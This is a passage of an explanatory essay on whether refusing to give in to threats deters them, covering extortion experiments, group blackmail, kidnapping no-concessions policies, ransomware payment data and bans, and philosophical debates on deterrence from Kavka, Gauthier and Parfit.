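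Later experiments put people in the extortioner's role. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for beating their partners. Those who played extortionately earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and their partners punished them by defecting, but they did not become more cooperative because the bonus still made extortion profitable. Deterrence therefore depends on everything the threatener stands to gain, including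 from third parties.

Power also matters, because it is hard for a refusal to hurt someone who can easily find another partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one treatment let the stronger player replace a partner. Of the 29 stronger players in that treatment, 13 behaved extortionately. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1 and the stronger players who did not extort earned 22.1.

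### One target among many

A threatener with many targets may care less about what it gets from any one of them than about the example that target sets for the rest. *Blackmail, continued* discusses group blackmail, and its main case is American prosecutors who inflate charges to obtain guilty pleas. When defendants refuse, prosecutors occasionally need to take one to trial and seek a ridiculous sentence to keep the threat believable. A defendant who announces that he will never accept such a bargain is not immune, and the announcement may lead prosecutors to choose him as the example.

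The payoffs from the husband's game show how badly a lone refuser can do. Suppose a threatener makes the same binding demand of 1,010 people, of whom 1,000 will pay and ten will refuse. It collects 10,000 from those who pay and spends 50 punishing the rest. Threatening everyone remains profitable until more than two thirds of them refuse. If one of the payers refuses instead, the threatener is only 15 worse off, but that person is 90 worse off than if he had paid.

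Punishing a refuser may even be profitable. If harming him costs the threatener 5 and frightens one other person into making a payment of 10 that he would otherwise have withheld, the threatener gains 5. Individual refusal is then useless as a deterrent, because the threatener profits from carrying out the threat. Under the incentive argument, a group therefore has good reason to refuse together, but each member has little reason to refuse alone.

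Refusers could escape punishment if the threatener were able to identify them and knew that it would never get anything from them. But some commenters on *Blackmail, continued* pointed out that other targets may see refusers going unpunished, not realize that the threatener can tell the difference, and refuse too, hoping to be spared. The threatener then has a reason to punish even those it knows will never give in. Another commenter doubted that prosecutors pay attention to such signals, and compared them to a short computer script that threatens multiple charges and seeks harsh punishment for anyone who does not plead guilty. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works. Enough refusals would presumably change it, but refusals by a small minority would not.

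The group might instead pay for its own resistance. *Blackmail, continued* includes suggestions to reward whichever target would lose least by refusing and to set up a common defence fund. If enough targets refuse, they can also overwhelm a threatener whose ability to punish is limited. One participant cited estimates that plea bargains settle 90 per cent or more of cases, and argued that the courts could not try all those defendants. He recalled reading about an attempt to organize the defendants in one court district to reject every bargain. He did not know how it had ended but guessed that it had failed, since each defendant would have done better by accepting a bargain.

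When a threatener can only punish everyone or no one, each target is tempted to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threat against ten people and points out that each may refuse in the hope that the others will pay enough to satisfy the threatener. Paying is also riskier than usual, because the threatener may still carry out the threat if somebody else refuses. Selfishness therefore makes the group harder to extort. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* finds that extortion strategies of Press and Dyson's kind are also harder to use in larger groups, because an extortioner has more difficulty guaranteeing itself a fixed multiple of its opponents' surplus as their number grows.

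An individual risks little by refusing to give in to threats where most people already refuse. A doctor in Finland wrote in the same discussion that patients' relatives often threatened formal complaints or bad press unless the hospital sent a fairly healthy grandfather straight to a nursing home. The doctor had never given in, and had suffered nothing worse than "some relatively harmless badmouthing". The doctor suggested that such threats often worked in the United States because enough trials and news stories there had gone badly for doctors.

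## What kidnappings and ransomware show about refusing to pay

Governments have refused kidnappers' demands on principle for about half a century, so kidnapping is a natural place to test the incentive argument. The debate often conflates three questions: whether refusing leads kidnappers to take fewer hostages, whether ransoms fund further violence, and who suffers when a government refuses. A ransom could buy weapons even if refusal never deterred anyone, and a policy that deterred most kidnappers could still lead to the deaths of hostages taken by the rest.

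### How the American policy hardened

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the U.S. no-concessions policy to a string of kidnappings in Latin America. The United States did not arrive at the policy by comparing alternatives. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil abducted the American ambassador and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. Brazil freed them, and American officials believed that a host country should do whatever was necessary to get a kidnapped diplomat back. Other governments in the region soon released prisoners for American diplomats, with tacit American approval. In 1970 Uruguay refused to free 150 prisoners for Dan Mitrione, an American adviser. American officials urged Uruguay to negotiate, and even considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but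 the kidnappers killed Mitrione after ten days.

The US government's attitude hardened as kidnappings and hijackings multiplied. In March 1973, gunmen from the Palestinian group Black September attacked a reception at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum and took several diplomats hostage, including the American ambassador and his deputy. One of their demands was freedom for Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this demand, he said of giving in to blackmail that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The gunmen heard the news, and hours later they murdered the two Americans and a Belgian. Nobody knows whether they would have spared them if he had not said this. Nixon's reply about one prisoner became general policy.

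Jenkins writes that American officials originally refused to pay ransoms to stop host governments from leaving them to deal with the kidnappers. Later they defended the policy as a deterrent, and more recently as a way to keep money from terrorists.

The US no-concessions policy is also narrower than it sounds. *‘No Concessions’?* (Gilbert 2019) lists four situations in which the United States does bargain: when a state holds the prisoner, when the captive is a soldier, when somebody else is paying, and when the kidnappers are not on the official list of foreign terrorist organisations. In 2014 it traded five Taliban prisoners for Army Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. In the 1980s the Reagan administration broke the policy by secretly selling arms to Iran, hoping that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. Some hostages came home as the arms arrived, but the kidnappers took new ones.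 A kidnapper who knew this history might reasonably doubt that Americans never pay.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The main statistical evidence that concessions lead to more kidnappings comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper uses a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model to test whether the rate of kidnappings goes up after terrorists have won concessions. A Poisson model treats kidnappings as rare events that occur at some underlying rate. The model also estimates changepoints from the data. These are dates on which the pattern shifts abruptly, perhaps because a new war has begun, and including them keeps one upheaval from distorting the results for the whole period. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives probabilities for the possible dates and effects instead of a single best guess.

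The researchers compared three groups: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession from somebody:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
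| Ten countries reported to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

For 2001–2013, Brandt and his colleagues found that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. The 87 per cent is for the United States and Britain, and estimates the increase they avoided by mostly refusing. For the longer period 1978–2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that concessions increased later kidnappings the most.

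These effects are large and in the direction the incentive argument predicts. But eight of the ten countries reported to pay are members of the European Union, so the results for those two groups are not independent. The table also shows that the groups behaved less differently than their reputations suggest. Kidnappers of citizens of the countries reported to pay won concessions in only about a quarter of cases, and before 2001 they won concessions less often than kidnappers of Americans did.

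The timing also makes it hard to tell whether ransoms caused more kidnappings. In the model, concessions raised the rate of kidnapping for the European Union after 2006 and for the ten paying countries after 2008. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were then operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. An expanding terrorist group would take more hostages and collect more ransoms, so both could rise without one causing the other. French Foreign Ministry data, which Gilbert quotes from a book by the press-freedom campaigner Joel Simon, show abductions of French citizens abroad rising from 11 a year in 2004 to 59 in 2008. Supporters of refusal can attribute this rise to French ransoms, but growing danger in places where French people worked could also explain it.

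### Do kidnappers avoid citizens of countries that refuse?

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's policy on ransom and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The United States and Britain have policies against paying ransom, yet 225 of the hostages were American, more than from any other country. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain 137.

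The American total is hard to compare with the French one because there are about five times as many Americans. A better comparison would use the number of each country's citizens who work or travel where kidnappers operate, but nobody has a good count of that. Britain and France make the fairest pair. They have similar populations, their citizens work in many of the same kinds of places, and their ransom policies differ sharply, but kidnappers took almost as many Britons as French people. This is evidence that refusing to pay does not greatly protect a country's citizens from kidnapping, though differences in where the two nationalities go could easily mask a modest effect.

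Jenkins reached a similar conclusion from older records. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. These counts show no apparent effect of a policy that began in 1973, and with an average of eight cases a year, one bad civil war can outweigh every other influence on the count. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, which Jenkins also reviews, found that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages but not who was taken hostage.

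Jenkins nevertheless thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Brazil is his clearest example. After the American ambassador's release, guerrillas seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador in little more than a year. The number of prisoners exchanged for each ambassador rose from 15 for the American to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss.

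If paying ransoms leads to more kidnappings, then refusing deters them, since deterrence just means fewer kidnappings than paying would have brought. The first effect is easier to accept because people can see a wave of abductions after a payment but can't see the abductions that a refusal prevents. Both studies could also be right. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the nationality afterwards, a French or German ransom makes it more profitable to take any Westerner. Payments would then increase kidnapping generally, as Brandt and his colleagues found, and an American refusal would do little for Americans in particular, as New America found. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. In that case, each government's refusal would help protect everyone, with most of the benefit going to other countries' citizens.

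### Why the record cannot settle it

The reply depends on whether kidnappers take whoever is at hand. In some countries, criminal gangs abduct anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorists, so national policies on ransom don't affect whom they take. But when Gilbert interviewed dozens of former members of the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla army, they told her that they had chosen their targets carefully, taking some people for ransom and others for attention or political concessions. Gilbert suspects that Islamic State did something similar. It asked several million euros for each European hostage but more than $100 million for the Americans James Foley and Steven Sotloff, a price it may never have expected to get.

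Such groups value publicity, unlike an ordinary blackmailer. Jenkins lists other things that kidnappers can gain without any concession: they can look important, embarrass a government, frighten off foreign investors and acquire human shields against bombing. A refusal can even help the group by giving it an excuse to kill the hostage and blame the government. The premise that threateners act for what the target might give them is false in these cases. It is true of a gang that wants cash, but such a gang may not care about Washington's policy, because it expects the hostage's family or employer to pay.

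Secrecy also makes the data less reliable. Governments that pay usually deny it. In 2014 Qatar arranged the release of an American journalist, Peter Theo Curtis, from al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate, and everyone involved denied that any money was paid. Jenkins notes that some terrorists believe even a successful rescue is a disguised deal. If researchers count some secret payers as refusers, countries that pay and countries that refuse will look more alike than they are, and a real effect of paying will be harder to detect. Gilbert observes that Simon dismissed the Brandt study because it relied on media reports, although the studies Simon preferred did too.

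Even perfect records would not show how many Americans would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid ransoms. Researchers can only estimate this from other countries or other years, which always differ in more than ransom policy.

The policy may also have shifted some kidnappings to other victims. When Argentina's government refused to bargain in the early 1970s, guerrillas turned from officials to company executives. Companies paid, and demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Refusal may have protected Argentine officials without reducing kidnappings in the country as a whole.

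Jenkins found that kidnapping rates depended more on what happened to the kidnappers than on how their demands were answered. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, but kidnappers are so likely to go to prison that the crime is uncommon. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in Brazil, where the government conceded every time, in Uruguay, where it made no concessions, and in Argentina, where companies paid. All three governments had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. This fits the incentive argument, since a kidnapper who expects to be paid and then caught still has a reason not to kidnap. Brandt and his colleagues, however, found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalists in the period.

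### Where the money goes and who pays for refusal

Even when a ransom doesn't encourage more kidnapping, it can do harm by funding other violence. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Jenkins's commentary after Foley's murder, calculates that the $132 million Foley's captors reportedly wanted would have bought several hundred thousand rifles on the black market, or paid for the attacks of 11 September 2001 more than 200 times over. New America replies that Westerners' ransoms were a minor source of income for Islamic State. That was probably true, since Islamic State ruled whole cities, but al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen relied on ransoms far more heavily. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, which Argentina's could get from a single kidnapping. This argument for refusing is strongest when the sum is large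 and the group has little other income, and weak when the payment is small and the group is rich.

Hostages suffer most of the harm from a refusal to pay. In New America's database, 43 per cent of American hostages had died, remained captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 per cent of all Western hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of British hostages and 25 per cent of Americans. Islamic State held four Americans in Syria, none of whom survived, but released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages there.

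Some of this gap must reflect hatred of the United States, but Loertscher and Milton note that jihadists regard France in much the same way and free far more of its citizens. A change in French policy also comes close to a test. In 2010 France decided to pay less often and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after the failed raid that began the new approach. If Gilbert is right about how kidnappers assign their captives, however, a ransom might not have saved everyone, because a group that has picked a hostage for a filmed execution may have no interest in selling that person.

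The most striking figures on both sides, taken at face value, allow a rough comparison. If refusing to pay keeps the number of kidnappings to 100, 43 of them end badly at the American rate. If paying raised the number by 87 per cent, to 187, and 19 per cent of those ended badly, the total would be about 36. Paying would then save a few lives, but it would also lead to 87 more abductions and to ransom payments. The figures aren't reliable enough as measures of what the policy causes to be taken at face value. But a policy of refusal could prevent many kidnappings and still not save lives, if it makes each remaining one deadlier.

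The people who decide to refuse are rarely the people who suffer for it. A blackmailed husband who refuses to pay bears the punishment himself and enjoys any peace that follows, whereas a hostage suffers to protect strangers who will never know they were at risk. American officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could be prosecuted for paying, although the Justice Department says it never considered prosecution and President Obama ruled it out in 2015. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect on kidnapping.

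### The Shalit exchange and its sequel

In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners in return for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom the Palestinian group Hamas had held for five years. One of those prisoners, Yahya Sinwar, became the leader of Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. After fifteen months of war, Israel again freed Palestinian prisoners in exchange for some of those hostages under the ceasefire of January 2025.

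This sequence does not prove that concessions lead to more hostage-taking, although many people think it does. It fits the incentive argument, since Israel had released more than a thousand prisoners for one captive and might release far more for 250. But Hamas seized Shalit before the 2011 deal, Israel had already been trading prisoners for captives for decades, and Hamas had other reasons to attack. No one can know whether the attack would have happened if Shalit had remained in captivity.

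Sinwar's part in it illustrates a different danger, that prisoner swaps can return capable people to an enemy. Jenkins argued in 2014 that swaps, unlike ransoms, do not finance the enemy. But returning such people would be harmful even if the exchange had encouraged nobody to take another hostage. The harm in this case is hard to estimate, because Hamas might have found another commander with similar plans.

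The exchanges of 2025 are no easier to interpret. A militant group could conclude that taking hostages will get prisoners released even by a government at war with it, or it could conclude from the destruction of Gaza that the losses were ruinous. Which lesson such groups draw will depend on what they value, and we can't tell that from one case.

### Ransomware

The incentive argument should fit ransomware better. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Most attackers want money, and there are far more cases than there are kidnappings of foreigners. But good data are still scarce. *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, a Dutch study, found that fewer than one in three victims had contacted the police, and many of the most widely quoted figures come from security companies with a commercial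 interest in the subject.

Whether victims get what they pay for depends on what the attacker did. If he encrypted the files, he can send a key, and the victim can immediately check that it works. One gang also offered technical support. According to *Ransomware (2022)*, a paper on attacks against Windows networks, 98 per cent of companies that paid in late 2019 received a working decryption tool.

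Even with a working decryption tool, victims may not recover all their data. Veeam reports from a 2025 survey that only 10 per cent of organisations that paid recovered more than 90 per cent of their data, and that most recovered less than half. Veeam has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells backup software, which is the alternative to paying. The same survey found that 69 per cent of those that paid had been attacked more than once, but without the rate for victims who refused, this does not show that paying leads to more attacks.

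Attackers increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it. A victim who pays them gets only a promise to delete the files, which he cannot verify. When police from several countries took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a Veeam-owned company that handles extortion cases for victims, describes a more recent case. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted. But a separate gang turned out to have samples of the data, and the extortion continued.

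Fewer victims of cyber extortion now pay. In Coveware's own cases, which are not a representative sample, 28 per cent of victims paid at the start of 2024, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). The share rose to 36 per cent in the next quarter, then fell to a record low of 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Among victims who had only had data stolen, it was 15 per cent. NL Digital Government reports a similar share for Dutch victims, 18 per cent, but puts the global average at 46 per cent. The size of that difference suggests that these figures depend heavily on who is asked.

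A University of Twente study of 481 ransomware attacks, conducted with the Dutch police and summarised in GÉANT's *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims*, found that organisations with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay than those without. Like the husband's partial confession, a backup reduces the harm that the threatener can do. Insurance had no effect on how often victims paid, but insured victims paid 2.8 times as much. Most of the firms with backups were presumably thinking of their own data rather than the next victim, so many refusals may not come from any policy of discouraging threats.

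If the incentive argument is right, falling payment rates should eventually make attackers give up or change their methods. The record of CL0P, a gang that steals data from many organisations at once through flaws in shared software, offers some support. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 20 per cent of the 100 to 150 organisations hit in one campaign paid, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the 2,000 to 3,000 hit in the next, a few months later. A third campaign affected several hundred organisations in 2024, and Coveware recorded no payments.

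Attackers care about how much they make, however, not the share of victims who pay. On those estimates, 20 to 30 victims paid in the first campaign and 50 to 75 in the second, so the number of payers more than doubled even though the rate fell by seven eighths. When one flaw exposes thousands of targets, each additional threat costs the gang almost nothing, so a very low payment rate may not deter it. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily reduce the gang's takings. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment in Coveware's cases halved to $150,000, but the average rose to almost $1.9 million because a few victims, notably law firms with secrets to protect, paid very large sums. Groups that specialise in stealing data were still among the most active.

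Police action seems to help against ransomware too. Computer Weekly reports on doctoral research at the University of Twente which found that Dutch police disrupted about half the ransomware groups they targeted, and that those that continued usually operated on a smaller scale.

### Banning payment

Some governments have tried to make victims refuse together by forbidding payment. North Carolina and Florida were the first American states to ban it for public bodies, according to The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). North Carolina's ban covers the entire public sector, including schools and the state university, while StateScoop notes that Florida's excludes educational institutions. An American task force on ransomware could not agree whether bans were a good idea. Critics expected attackers to turn to organisations that could still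 pay, as Argentina's guerrillas had. Government Technology reports that people who study hacking doubted that bans would reduce attacks. It remains unclear whether either state's ban has reduced them.

Britain is planning a broader ban on ransom payments. Government departments there are already forbidden to pay, as Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware* explains. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would extend the ban to the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and to operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), relies on the incentive argument that criminals will not bother to attack organisations that cannot pay. The extension is not yet law, but ministers intend to include it in the forthcoming National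 Security Bill.

Private companies outside those sectors will still be allowed to pay. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours. An earlier plan would have required victims to tell officials before paying, but the government no longer mentions it, according to Martin (2026) in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. Victims will now only have to disclose a payment afterwards.

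A ban is harder to go back on than the kind of vow that Lapan and Sandler studied, because a hospital manager who paid would be breaking the law, while a government that gave in would only be breaking a promise. But the ban can deter only attackers who know that it covers their target, and the government says that for security reasons it will not publish a full list of the infrastructure covered. A criminal can recognise a hospital or a council but may not know that a private supplier is barred from paying. When Martin asked how the ban would deter a criminal who didn't know this, a government spokesperson did not respond.

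Hospitals will be the hardest test of the ban. Veeam cites research that found death rates 35 to 41 per cent higher in hospitals hit by ransomware. If attackers believe the ban will hold and choose other targets, patients will be safer. If they attack at random, or expect ministers to find a way to pay once people start dying, a hospital without good backups will no longer be able to pay to get its systems back.

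## Whether it is rational to keep a resolution to refuse

A husband who has resolved never to pay a blackmailer can change his mind after the demand arrives, whereas a law against paying would still bind him. Suppose the acquaintance has already left his letter with the lawyer, so exposure is certain unless the husband pays. He loses 100 if he refuses and 10 if he pays. Suppose also that nobody else will ever hear of the demand and that he expects no further demands, so refusing would not deter anyone.

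He had a good reason to resolve to refuse. If blackmailers were sure to threaten a man who would pay, but only 2 per cent likely to threaten one who would refuse, the resolution cut his expected loss from 10 to 2. He was threatened anyway. Keeping the resolution would now leave him 90 worse off than paying, and it is too late to prevent the threat. But if he ought to pay once threatened, and knows this in advance, he may be unable to resolve sincerely to refuse.

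Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through nuclear deterrence. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) describes two nuclear-armed nations, A and B. B would like to attack A if A will not retaliate. A wants above all to avoid an attack, but if attacked, it would be worse off retaliating than not. If B knows this, it has no reason to fear A's threat. Blackmail has the same structure. The blackmailer would like to threaten someone who will pay. The husband wants above all to avoid a threat, but if threatened, he would rather pay than refuse. In both cases, the best protection may be to intend to do something harmful and pointless.

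Nuclear retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, while the husband's refusal mainly harms him. Deterrence therefore raises a moral question as well as a question about rationality, and answering one does not always answer the other.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) defines a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes that (1) to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs; (2) this intention would very likely prevent the offence; (3) the harm from the offence and the harm he threatens are both very large, and the second is roughly equal to the first or smaller; and (4) if the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

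Kavka's example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. He thought such situations would be rare, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. He assumed that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the highest expected utility, if it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate passes this test because it will very likely prevent the attack. Retaliating would still be wrong, because the situation is defined that way.

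This contradicts what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. He admitted that the principle seems obvious. A man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is about as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour keeps quiet. But people normally intend an act because they want to do it or want something it will bring. The defender wants neither, and he adopts the intention hoping never to have to act on it. Kavka argued that a moral assessment has to count the "autonomous effects" of such an intention, which are its effects on other people's conduct that do not depend on anyone carrying it out.

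The second paradox is that a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate, even though forming it would be right. He is not good if he does not accept the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for him, and he is not rational if he accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway. He can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful person could form it easily. Kavka concluded that a good person might even have a duty to corrupt himself. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues instead that rational people can form and keep such an intention while knowing that it would be irrational to carry it out.

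One of Kavka's examples is closer to blackmail. A small country may deter a larger one from invading by being disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. Here much of the harm falls on the people who resist, so the conflict arises even for someone who cares only about the country's own interests.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed that the difficulty does not depend on war or threats. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether the person has the intention at midnight. If so, the money will be in the bank by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and the recipient will then be free not to drink.

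Most people would gladly accept a day's illness in exchange for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking will achieve nothing except illness. A rational person can foresee this at midnight, and someone who expects not to drink does not intend to drink. Planning to form the intention and then drop it doesn't work either, because a person with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form intentions at will, because intentions rest on reasons for the act itself, and the million dollars is a reason only for having the intention.

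The husband has the same problem. Being known as a refuser helps him by deterring threats, but that advantage gives him no reason to refuse once someone has threatened him anyway. His task looks easier in one respect, because a convincing refuser will probably never face a threat, whereas the toxin drinker is certain to reach the afternoon, when he must choose whether to drink. The husband may therefore manage to form his resolution by not thinking too hard about what he would do if threatened, but a shrewd blackmailer will think about it.

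### Three answers

Kavka reports that Anthony Kenny used the Wrongful Intentions Principle to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. According to Kroon, Kenny thought that even being willing to retaliate was gravely immoral, whether or not the person had finally decided to do it.

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, also rejected both the use of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them. To isolate the role of intention, he imagined a shield that sends half of all incoming missiles back to their launch sites, some of them near cities. If the shield put as many civilians at risk as a policy of retaliation would, someone who judges policies only by their consequences would have to treat the two alike, apart from differences such as cost and the danger of accidents. Dworkin thought intention makes a moral difference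 because people show their values in how they reason about what to do rather than in what their actions happen to cause.

Kenny's answer hardly applies to the husband, since accepting exposure instead of paying is not wrong. It matters more for a government that vows never to ransom hostages. The kidnappers, not the government, would do the killing, so refusing is not obviously wrong in the way bombing a city is. But anyone who accepts Kenny's answer and thinks a government must save a hostage when it can would have to condemn the vow as well as the refusal, however many kidnappings the vow prevented.

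In 1984 David Gauthier argued the opposite, that retaliation can be rational because the intention to retaliate is rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out the argument as follows. Forming the intention is rational because it gives the defender the best prospects. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliation must be rational too, even though it does the defender no good. By the same reasoning, if the husband was rational to resolve to refuse, he is rational to refuse now.

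As MacIntosh notes, this looks like wishful thinking. It would be useful if retaliation were rational, but that does not make it so. Gauthier's defence was a different view of rational choice, on which people should adopt the disposition that benefits them most and then act on it, instead of looking for the most beneficial act each time.

Mark Vorobej objected that the most beneficial disposition changes, and MacIntosh developed the point. Before any threat, the husband does best to be disposed to refuse, but once the letter is with the lawyer, he does best to be disposed to pay. If rational acts are those that follow from the best disposition, he should then adopt the second disposition and pay. He could have foreseen this, so he could not rationally have resolved to refuse. Gauthier might reply that resolutions don't protect a person who keeps choosing again. MacIntosh answers that this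 is only a reason to wish that one could not choose again. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitments ensured that the defender would carry out the threat.

Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the acts it requires. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Similarly, he called an officer who has protected his country by becoming ready to commit a massacre "a strange mixture of good and evil", and didn't think anyone needed a single verdict on him.

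On Lewis's view, the husband was right to resolve to refuse, and his bad luck doesn't show otherwise, but he should now break the resolution if he can. This seems the most natural description of the case, but it means that the resolution can deter someone only if something in the husband would make him refuse against his own better judgement. Lewis accepted that rightly forming an intention might cause someone to wrongly carry it out.

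### Gauthier's revision

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up part of his earlier position. He proposed that a person who has made a commitment should compare how his life will go if he keeps it with how it would have gone if he had never made one. If keeping it leaves him at least as well off, he should keep it, even if breaking it would be better still. If keeping it leaves him worse off, the commitment was foolish and he should do whatever is now best.

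By this test it is rational to drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The test also favours keeping useful promises. In one example, a farmer who needs help with his harvest promises to help his neighbour a week later in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. By the test, he should still help when his turn comes, because he is better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone.

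Gauthier treated threats differently. Suppose the farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless his neighbour keeps helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops helping. If the farmer had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having no usable lane. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier concluded that carrying it out would be irrational, and that a rational person who understood this could not sincerely make the threat.

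The husband's resolution resembles the farmer's threat. He has to keep it only if it has failed, and keeping it leaves him at −100, whereas he would have been at −10 if he had never made it. So by Gauthier's new test, he should pay.

But Gauthier allowed for policies that lose on some occasions. A firm may do well overall by retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices, even if retaliating sometimes leaves it worse off. It should then retaliate on those occasions too, provided it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose that without a policy of refusing, the husband would have lost a total of 120 by paying twelve blackmailers, including this one. With the policy, only this one has threatened him, and he will lose 100 by refusing. By Gauthier's test he should refuse, even if he will never face another threat. The usual argument from reputation does not imply this,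 because it counts only the future threats that a refusal will prevent.

If exposure would cost him 1,000, the policy would no longer have been worthwhile and he should pay. Gauthier drew the same limit for what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. No policy could include such threats, because a rational person would know he would not go through with them. Gauthier suggested that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, and that in a world of fully rational people it might never make sense to threaten anyone.

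### The bomb and the coconut

Past benefits seem an odd reason to accept a loss now. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, made this objection with a story about two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out whatever he threatens, and regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

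The threat-ignorer had good reason to acquire his disposition to ignore threats, and Gauthier at first accepted that it was therefore rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier later held that acting on such a disposition is rational only if the person still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. This seems to allow the threat-ignorer to hand over the coconut.

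Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had earlier saved the man's life. The disposition has therefore done him more good than harm, so the revised view again implies that he should refuse and die over a coconut. Parfit also added a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so giving in would no longer mean a life of slavery. He thought it plainly irrational to refuse then. The husband whose policy has already spared him eleven blackmailers is in much the same position, except that he has less to lose.

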